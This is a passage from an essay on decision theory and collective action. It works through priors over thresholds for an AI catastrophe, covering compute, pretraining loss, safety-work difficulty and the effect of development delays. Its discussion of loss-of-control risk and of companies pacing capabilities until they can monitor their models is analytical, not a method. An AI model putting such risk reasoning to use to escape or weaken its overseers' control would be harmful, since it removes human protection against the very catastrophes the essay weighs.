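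Fanciullo varies the desert case by replacing the other 9,999 people with a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. One more pint seems pointless either way, even though success is as uncertain as it was with the people. Nefsky could reply that her conditions refer to people's acts, and a machine does not act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to release a pint as the person it replaces. The extra pint has the same effects as before, so it is hard to see why the reason for adding it should disappear. In a further version, the other people have no wish to help but may slip on a wet floor and spill their water into the cart. Those spills would apparently count as acts, so Nefsky's theory gives a reason to contribute when other people might spill their water into the cart, but not when machines might release it.

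Nye and colleagues offer the most useful test because it requires a choice between two ways of helping. A worker can help organize a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers, and three other workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance of happening. The night shift needs four organizers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join.

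| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers needed | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of success if the worker joins | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success if the worker does not | 50% | 0% |
| Difference the worker makes | 0 | 50 percentage points |

The worker should obviously choose the night shift. But Nefsky's theory, as Nye and colleagues interpret it, gives no reason to prefer that shift, because on either shift success is equally uncertain, too few organizers could cause failure, and the worker would be one of four organizers if the effort succeeded. Nye and colleagues propose keeping the idea of helping but measuring how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference. This repairs the theory, but anyone using it to choose between acts must then do the same calculation as before.

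### When a group could succeed but nobody expects it to

Chappell argues that a small chance of making a difference does not make the verdict on an individual differ from the verdict on the group. If slack in the supply chain is so great that even all the people who would change their behaviour for moral reasons could not get production past the next threshold, then neither the group nor any one member has reason to bother. If they are numerous enough to reach the threshold, none of them has good grounds for being unusually confident that one more person will make no difference. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell adds that Budolfson's argument depends on consumption being predictable, and that people who are thinking of giving up meat should be quite unsure how many others will soon do so.

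The first half of this reply is right, but the second half fails if the members of a group have good evidence about what the others will do. Suppose a farm will close a shed that produces 20,000 chickens a year if 500 particular customers stop buying, and each of the 500 would stop if the rest did. For ten years, only about 20 of them have gone without chicken at any one time. Each customer reasonably expects this to continue and correctly concludes that stopping would achieve nothing, even though the 500 together could close the shed.

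The average effect and the expected effect support different decisions only if a customer is very confident that the others will not all stop. The average effect is 20,000/500 = 40 chickens per person. If a customer thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that all the others will stop this year, the expected effect of stopping is also 40 chickens. A 1% chance would raise it to 200. But if ten years of experience justify putting the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected effect is a fifth of a chicken, and a customer who enjoys chicken may reasonably keep buying it.

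Chappell says that if other people are determined to do harm whatever one does, the fault lies with them and not with a theory on which one should not waste effort. This fits the example of two stubborn voters in *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem*. Both vote for a mediocre candidate and would even if the other switched to a better one. A split vote would elect nobody, the worst result, so neither can improve matters alone. Several philosophers respond by condemning people who would refuse to do their part if everyone else did theirs. The paper's counterexample is a faulty voting machine that accepts only matching votes. Each voter would now support the better candidate if the other did, so neither is uncooperative, but they still elect the mediocre one.

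The case of the 500 customers illustrates the same point without a strange machine. None of them is stubborn, and each has judged the others correctly. The problem comes from what they expect of each other. If each expected the other 499 to stop, each would be certain of being pivotal, and they would all have reason to stop. By expected value, everyone chooses correctly in both situations, although one situation is much better than the other.

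It doesn't follow that a customer should stop buying chicken on her own, because changing what the others expect would be more useful. For instance, she could circulate a pledge that takes effect only if all 500 people sign it. A signer loses almost nothing if the campaign fails, so even a very small chance of success can justify signing. The pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had no such condition.

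### One's own choice as evidence

Fullhart thinks there may be a reason to contribute even without influence over the others. His argument depends on a dispute about how to calculate expected value. *Causal decision theory* uses the probability that an outcome would result if the person did the act. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of the outcome given that the person does the act, even if the act is only a sign of the outcome and not a cause of it.

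The two theories disagree about a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Fullhart takes from the philosopher David Lewis. Two prisoners decide separately whether to inform on each other. Each receives $1,000 for informing, and each also receives $1 million if the other stays silent. A causal decision theorist informs, because this brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the other person does. An evidential decision theorist who thinks the two of them reason alike treats staying silent as good evidence that the other will too. If c is the probability that they choose the same way, staying silent has the higher expected value on this view when

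1,000,000c > 1,000c + 1,001,000(1 − c)

which is true when c is greater than 0.5005. So even a very weak tendency to choose alike is enough.

Fullhart applies this to a voter in New Jersey, where the better candidate, Daisy, is well over 99% certain to win, so the vote has almost no chance of being pivotal. But people with similar backgrounds and opinions tend to vote alike, and some of the people who resemble this voter live in swing states. If she votes, that is slight evidence that they will too.

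Fullhart gives no figure for how much evidence one vote provides, but a simple model yields one. Suppose that Daisy will win if at least half of a group of one million like-minded people vote, and that one voter in the group knows that 500 of 1,000 other members will vote. The voter started with a uniform prior over the share who would vote, and she treats herself as one more random member. Her estimate of the share of the remaining members who will vote is then 502/1,003 given that she votes and 501/1,003 given that she stays at home, a difference of about 1,000 votes across the group. Her uncertainty about the total has a standard deviation of about 16,000 votes, so her chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 40,000. But Daisy's chance of winning is about 2.5 percentage points higher given that the voter votes than given that she stays at home.

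A causal decision theorist will reject the 2.5-point figure because the other thousand people will vote or stay at home regardless of what she does. Her voting may be evidence about their choices, but it doesn't affect them. This is correct if the aim is to estimate what one act changes, and the answer remains 1 in 40,000. Evidential decision theorists reply that people who follow their theory end up richer in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theorists answer that those people had better opportunities, because the other prisoner was more likely to stay silent. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

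Even on the evidential theory, the extra reason may be small. If the voter had information about 100,000 similar people, her own choice would be evidence of only about ten other votes. She may also know, before she decides, that she likes Daisy and usually votes. She can already infer something about people like her from those facts, so her decision adds less evidence. Fullhart replies that more information can also reveal a stronger connection between her choice and other people's. He thinks that even if whatever brings out Daisy's supporters also brings out her opponents, the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. He also accepts the theory's odd consequence that someone who has always voted for the loser might have to vote for the worse candidate, because doing so would be evidence that the better one will win.

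If the 500 chicken customers know that they all reason in the same way, each can treat their own decision to stop buying as evidence that the other 499 will stop. Evidential decision theory may then imply that they should all stop. Their ten-year record counts against this only if it shows that the others would keep buying even when someone who reasons like them decides to stop.

### Where an hour does most

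Nye and colleagues think that which collective effort to join is a more important question than whether to contribute or do nothing. They argue that, other things being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. They would apply this even to people who contribute out of fairness, virtue or a wish to take part.

In one example, a popular candidate for governor has a commanding lead and plenty of volunteers, while several candidates for less important local offices are in close races and need help. The governor's victory would do 100 times as much good as a local candidate's, but an evening of volunteering has a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding the governor's race and a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a local one. The evening would then do ten times as much expected good in the local race. A volunteer who considered only the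 importance of the office and the candidate's chance of victory would wrongly choose the governor's race.

A volunteer's reasons to help in each race are proportional to the expected benefit of helping there, but the volunteer need not divide time in that proportion. If an evening is expected to do ten times as much good in the local race, the volunteer should spend every evening there until extra help becomes less useful or the other race tightens. The same comparison explains why Nye and colleagues recommend organizing unions and lobbying officials over arguing with strangers on social media.

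Comparing two efforts can also be easier than calculating the exact effect of either. The volunteer may not know whether an evening's work has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding the local race. If the chance of deciding the governor's race is 1 in 1 million, the local race is the better choice in both cases, and would be unless its chance fell below 1 in 10,000.

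## Choosing a prior over the threshold for an AI catastrophe

No catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence has happened, so nobody has records to consult like those that show a shopper how butchers reorder or a voter how often underdogs win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes losing control of AI systems and the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. Someone who wants to know how much one act raises or lowers such a risk has to choose a prior with very little experience to go on.

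The threshold could be the level of AI capability at which a catastrophe occurs, which a company might cross by training a more powerful model. It could also be the amount of safety work needed to prevent one, which an extra month of research might complete. More capable systems probably need more safety work, so anyone who uses both thresholds shouldn't treat them as independent.

### Four factors of ten

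Suppose that a model's capability depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and that the threshold lies between 10^26 and 10^30 operations. Someone who knows nothing else might spread the probability evenly over operations or evenly over factors of ten.

| Where the threshold lies | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 operations | 0.09% | 25% |
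| 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 9% | 25% |
| 10^29 to 10^30 | 90% | 25% |

The uniform prior gives a 1% chance that the threshold is below 10^28, and the log-uniform prior gives a 50% chance. If a developer doubles its largest training run from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 operations, the chance of crossing the threshold is 0.1% on the uniform prior and 7.5% on the log-uniform one.

A prior chosen on one scale is simple to convert to the other: if f(x) is the density per operation at x, the density per unit of ln x is x × f(x). If a prior is flat per operation, its density on the logarithmic scale therefore grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in x. But choosing the scale on which the prior should be flat takes some knowledge of the subject, because someone with no idea where the threshold is has no basis for preferring either one.

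The way developers increase compute favours measuring it in factors of ten. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times as large as the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern; continuing it would have required 10^27 operations. A uniform prior up to 10^30 would put about a thousandth of its probability on the whole range from the first of these models to a run of that size.

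Raw compute has another weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. If the gains multiply, the combined factor is about 44. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, so the factor may be quite different for the largest models. If it were the same, a capability that took 10^28 operations at the start of a six-year period would take about 2 × 10^26 at the end. A developer using 10^26 operations would then need only about twice as much compute to reach it, instead of 100 times as much.

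### How fast the present level can move

One alternative to compute is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers base shared safety standards on the measure. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that under this proposal each company would commit not to pass a given limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

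METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed pretraining loss for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity, a form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere in the next 0.3 of decline in log-perplexity (an invented range), the chance of crossing it within a year would be 7% at the old pace and 52% at the new one. The prior over the threshold is the same in both cases, and only the fall in log-perplexity over the year differs.

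The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The model it finished around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and plenty of unused computing power remained for later models. On this account, much of the jump was catching up. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the explanation to accept unless someone offers a better one. A forecast of next year's level should therefore allow for a fall of 0.02 as well as one of 0.16.

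Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If a catastrophe had required abilities that o3 had and GPT-4o lacked, the two models would have been on opposite sides of the threshold despite their similar loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

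Other measures also differ on the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found acceleration in all but one, which was based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. There is no agreed scale on which equal steps bring equal danger. Anyone who puts a flat prior on loss should at least repeat the calculation on another scale, and distrust the answer if it changes a lot.

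### Safety work of unknown difficulty

The amount of safety work is easier to measure, since one can count hours or dollars. Suppose a research effort will prevent a catastrophe if it reaches a threshold somewhere between 10^4 and 10^6 units, and will achieve nothing if it falls short. A unit might be a month of one person's work. The chance that one more unit is pivotal is then the density of the prior at the final total of everyone else's work.

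With a uniform prior, that chance is 1/990,000, or about 1 in a million, wherever the others stop. A uniform prior is easiest to defend when the range is narrow. If the threshold were certainly between 100,000 and 120,000 units, the uniform and log-uniform densities would never differ by more than 10%. When the range spans a factor of 100, a uniform prior is hard to defend as a way to represent ignorance, because it implies a 91% chance that the problem needs more than 100,000 units, which is a fairly confident opinion about its difficulty.

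Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the case for the log-uniform prior in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He has in mind one-off problems, such as proving a conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, where people cannot guess the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that no stretch from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold. Someone that unsure should have a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, and it can't be very narrow. Over its central part, a flat line is then a tolerable approximation, usually within a factor of about two. If x and y are the ends of the range, the chance of success by the time the total reaches z is

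ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

and the chance that one more unit succeeds is

1/(z × ln(y/x))

In the example, ln(y/x) is ln 100, or 4.6. One more unit has about a 20 in a million chance of being pivotal when the total is 10^4 units, and about a 0.7 in a million chance when it is 3 × 10^5. Each doubling of the total adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, so one more unit is less likely to be pivotal as the total grows.

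By Cotton-Barratt's own test, the example's range is too narrow for a person who has almost no idea where the threshold is, because it puts a 50% chance on each factor of ten. Lowering that to 30% would require a range of at least 3.3 factors of ten. The chance at each point inside the original range would then fall by 40%, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. For the same reason, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that problems differ less in tractability than people tend to assume. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Even if the range covered ten factors of ten, a doubling would add 3 percentage points.

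*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the log-uniform model to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and warns against relying on a single best guess of how much work the problem needs. Suppose the best guess is 150,000 units, others will supply 100,000, and a campaign could add another 100,000. Someone who treats the guess as certain will conclude that the problem will be solved only if the campaign goes ahead. Under a log-uniform prior from 10^4 to 10^6, the campaign adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", the attitude that one's own effort will probably not decide the matter but is still worth making.

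Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where a flat logarithmic prior is wrong. If the task includes a routine part known to take 1,000 units, the whole task can't take fewer than 1,000, and much of the probability may be just above that. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, the prior has a spike there. If the problem may be impossible, the chance per unit has to be multiplied by the probability that the problem is solvable.

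### Treating each unit as a trial

Another approach starts from the *hazard*, the chance that the next unit reaches the threshold, given that earlier ones haven't. A constant hazard suits repeated attempts with known odds, such as rolling a die until it shows a six. If fewer than 10^4 units of safety work can't succeed, and there is an even chance that 10^5 will be enough, a constant hazard above 10^4 units comes to 7.7 in a million per unit.

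Nobody knows the odds that a year of AI research will succeed, but a run of failures is evidence that they are low. Tom Davidson used this reasoning in a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, on when developers would create artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which also gave the chance of a surprise in Richard's T-shirt sales, and counted each year of research as a trial. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

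Davidson rejected this because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He replaced that with a first-trial probability chosen by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. In the version he favours, if the first trial has a chance of 1/X, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of

1/(X + n)

With X at 300, the chance of AGI in the next year falls to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The result depends on what counts as a trial. Treating percentage increases in researcher-years as trials gave 8%, and treating increases in computing power as trials gave 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

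The method also applies to thresholds for safety work. When n is much larger than X, the chance is close to 1/n. Cotton-Barratt starts from a prior with no preferred scale and obtains the same form, a constant divided by the work done so far, so the two ways of representing ignorance largely agree.

Direct evidence can quickly outweigh such priors, as Davidson's later work illustrates. He designed the 2021 estimate for somebody who knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet produced AGI. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that the assessment had made him much more inclined to expect AI to automate AI research soon, because AI was already much better at such research than he had realised. It had made him only moderately more inclined to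 expect progress to speed up by itself afterwards.

### One peak or two

Someone with a best guess for the threshold, perhaps based on similar research programmes, may prefer a prior with one peak. The table includes a lognormal prior (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 300,000 units and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the threshold is between 180,000 and 500,000 units.

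Cotton-Barratt expects the prior to have one peak unless people have distinct ideas about how the task might be completed, as some people do about AI safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, preventing a catastrophe takes a substantial scientific effort that can succeed. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic considers all three plausible but gives no probabilities. Someone who believes mainly in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios has a prior with two peaks. The last row of the table shows a version of this prior that fits the example's range, with half the probability around 20,000 units and half around 800,000, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm.

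All figures are chances per million that one more unit is pivotal.

| Prior over the safety work needed | Others stop at 10^4 | Others stop at 10^5 | Others stop at 3 × 10^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-uniform | 22 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Constant hazard, even chance by 10^5 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Declining hazard, even chance by 10^5 | 11 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Lognormal, one peak | 0.000000007 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
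| Two peaks | 4.6 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |

If the others stop at 10^4 units, the chance that one more unit triggers the catastrophe depends heavily on the prior. It is 7 in 10^15 under the lognormal prior, about three billion times smaller than under the log-uniform one. At 3 × 10^5 units, every prior except the two-peaked one gives a chance between 0.6 and 2.7 in a million, because each spreads much of its probability over several hundred thousand units around that point. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a chance of 0.7 in a million means that one unit of work causes about 5,800 deaths in expectation. The two-peaked prior gives about 85.

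The extreme figure of 7 in 10^15 depends on two assumptions that few people could justify being certain of. The first is that the others will stop at exactly 10^4 units. If their total is instead lognormal around 10^4 with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, so that it could easily be nearly three times larger or smaller, the chance rises by a factor of more than three million, to 2.5 in 100 million. The second assumption is that the lognormal prior is right. A person who gives it 90% of the weight and the log-uniform prior 10% gets about 2 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the log-uniform prior, so the less favoured possibility determines the answer, as the surprise order did for Richard's T-shirts.

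Anthropic expects its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone assigns a 40% probability to safety being so easy that the work is already done, 40% to safety being impossible, and 20% to intermediate scenarios, with a log-uniform prior over the threshold from 10^4 to 10^6 units. At 3 × 10^5 units, the chance per unit of reaching the threshold is 20% of 0.7 in a million, or 0.14 in a million. The two extremes add nothing to this figure, but they may still affect what a researcher should work on, because if safety is impossible, the useful act is to help show this in time for people to stop. Anthropic describes this as its role in pessimistic scenarios.

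### From a probability of catastrophe to a chance of preventing it

People are often more willing to give a probability of catastrophe than a prior over units of work. If their belief about the gap has a single peak, that probability alone sets a lower limit on the effect of an act, just as an underdog's chance of winning sets a lower limit on the effect of a vote.

Suppose a researcher expects the others' work to stop at 3 × 10^5 units and thinks there is a 20% chance that this will be too little. The threshold can be at most 700,000 units above that total. If the most likely place for it is below the total, the lower limit on the chance per unit is

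0.2/700,000 ≈ 0.3 in a million

If the most likely place is above the total, the 80% on the lower side is spread over only 290,000 units, and the lower limit is about 2.8 in a million. If she doesn't know which side the most likely place is on, she can rely only on 0.3 in a million. That figure becomes 0.7 in a million if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and 0.014 in a million if it is 1%.

The limit also depends on the scale, because a belief can have one peak on a logarithmic scale and two on an ordinary one. If the researcher is confident of a single peak on the logarithmic scale, she should measure the upper side as ln(10^6/(3 × 10^5)), which is 1.2. Dividing 0.2 by 1.2, and then by 3 × 10^5 to convert back to units, gives about 0.55 in a million.

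The lower limit for a single-peaked prior doesn't apply to a prior with two peaks. The two-peaked prior in the table also implies a 50% chance that 3 × 10^5 units will be too little, but the chance that one more unit is pivotal is 0.01 in a million, nearly 70 times below that limit. Almost all the probability is on thresholds either far below the total, where the work is already sufficient, or far above it, where one more unit won't help. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% can therefore disagree by a factor of 70 or more about the value of a month's research.

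As with elections, this happens only if the peaks are narrow. Doubling the width of both peaks raises the chance to 0.3 in a million. A researcher who believes that safety is either easy or very hard, but has only a vague idea of how easy or how hard, will therefore get an estimate close to those from the other priors.

### What survival so far shows

Existing AI systems have not caused a catastrophe. If the threshold is a level of capability, and crossing it would have caused visible harm at once, the threshold must be above the present level. The probability that the next increase in capability will cross it depends on the prior.

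Take the log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^30 operations again, and suppose that developers have reached 10^27 safely. Before they began, the step from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 had a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. The chance is now 10%, because the prior places the threshold somewhere before 10^30 and only three of the four factors of ten remain. Under a declining hazard, survival lowers the chance for the next doubling. If each doubling is a trial and the first had a 1 in 12 chance of ending in catastrophe, then after three harmless ones the next has a 1 in 15 chance. Under a constant hazard, survival doesn't change the chance.

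Someone who is sure of an upper end to the range should accept the first of these results. Few people have grounds for being sure, and the rest should treat a safe record as some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence when the record is short. Davidson made a similar point about AGI, arguing that the failure to build it so far is not a strong reason to think it unlikely in the near future.

We learn much less about safety work from survival, because a period without catastrophe doesn't show whether the work done so far is sufficient. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the prior below the work already done only if people would have recognised success. People can see whether a fusion reactor produces power, but they can't tell whether safety research has reached its threshold until an AI system is powerful enough to test it. The table therefore uses the density at the final total, not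 the hazard.

Nor does it do much to separate the easy cases from the impossible ones. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until developers create very powerful systems. Suppose a person begins by thinking the two equally likely, and that a world in which safety is impossible would have had a 95% chance of getting this far without a catastrophe. Getting this far then raises the probability that safety is easy only from 50% to 51%. If half of such worlds would already have had one, it would rise to 67%. (There is a further complication for catastrophes that kill everyone, since no one would be left to observe them, and philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.)

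A delay between cause and effect weakens the evidence in the same way that a slow collapse of the fish stock does. If a deployed system is going to cause a catastrophe next year, we have already passed the capability threshold.

### Weeks of delay

Some acts change when dangerous AI arrives but may not change whether it causes a catastrophe. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

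Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

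If a catastrophe will follow anyway, a delay gives its victims more time. For eight billion people, a delay of two and a half days adds up to about 55 million years of life. But if AI turns out well, the delay postpones its benefits, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases. So the effect on timing alone could be good or bad.

A delay can also prevent the catastrophe, if safety researchers use the time to reach their threshold first. In the invented example, suppose they complete 100,000 units a year and would have 300,000 when dangerous systems arrive without the delay. The table shows how many percentage points the delay adds to their chance of success.

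| Measure | Modelled delay | Extra units of safety work | Log-uniform prior | Two-peaked prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2.5 days | 700 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 35,000 | 2.4 | 0.06 |

Under the log-uniform prior, even the six-week pause prevents four million deaths in expectation. This figure depends entirely on the invented inputs, but it illustrates why a delay of days shouldn't be treated as zero. Under the two-peaked prior, the expected effect of every measure is roughly 40 to 70 times smaller.

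Amodei and Lifland disagree about where the threshold is, though neither has published a prior over it. Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, argues that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

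Suppose one person thinks the time needed is equally likely to be any length up to two years, and another thinks it is somewhere between five and fifteen years. If nobody else causes any delay, the first person should give a two-month delay a 1 in 12 chance of being enough, and the second should give it no chance. The second person should still value those two months if they might form part of a much longer slowdown, because whether there is enough time depends on the total delay. Lifland favours an immediate pause partly because it would signal seriousness to China, making an international agreement more likely. Such an effect on other countries' decisions could be far larger than the effect of the delay itself.

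### Which priors the evidence counts against

The uniform prior over raw compute is the worst option. It puts 90% of the probability in the last factor of ten, although developers have usually grown their models by multiples. Better data and methods also shift any threshold measured in operations. A fixed limit on pretraining loss has a related problem. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies facing such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which would raise their models' capability without changing their pretraining loss. The evidence also counts against a constant chance per calendar year, since the loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen seven times as fast as before, whatever the cause. Laplace's rule is a poor starting point for a hard problem because it gives the first attempt an even chance of success.

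Very narrow peaks are possible, but justifying one requires evidence that no one has produced. The lognormal prior gives a month of safety research a 7 in 10^15 chance of mattering. A person can't responsibly dismiss the research on that basis unless they can explain how they know the difficulty of an unsolved problem to within a factor of about two. The same applies to a prior with two narrow peaks and nothing between them.

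A log-uniform prior, or a declining hazard, is a reasonable default for the amount of safety work needed. The endpoints are a matter of judgement, but widening the range from 10^4–10^6 to 10^3–10^8 only lowers the chance that a unit of work is pivotal, at 3 × 10^5 units, from 0.7 to 0.3 in a million. The probability that safety is already solved or impossible matters more, because it reduces this chance in proportion and is hard to estimate from theory or the record so far. Under the log-uniform prior, the forecast of other people's work matters most, because a final total 30 times larger makes each unit 30 times less likely to be pivotal.

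Treating safety as a single threshold is also a judgement. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers fields that contain many separate problems. If AI safety is like that, and each solution removes some of the risk, the harm is graded, and knowing roughly where the total will end up changes the expected effect much less than it would with a single threshold. Capability thresholds don't even have a good default prior, because people haven't agreed on a scale.

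Some people may be able to improve on these defaults. METR's staff saw internal evidence at Anthropic about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the company redacted most of what they found most informative. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. An insider might therefore hold a narrower prior than the public, but apparently not a very narrow one.
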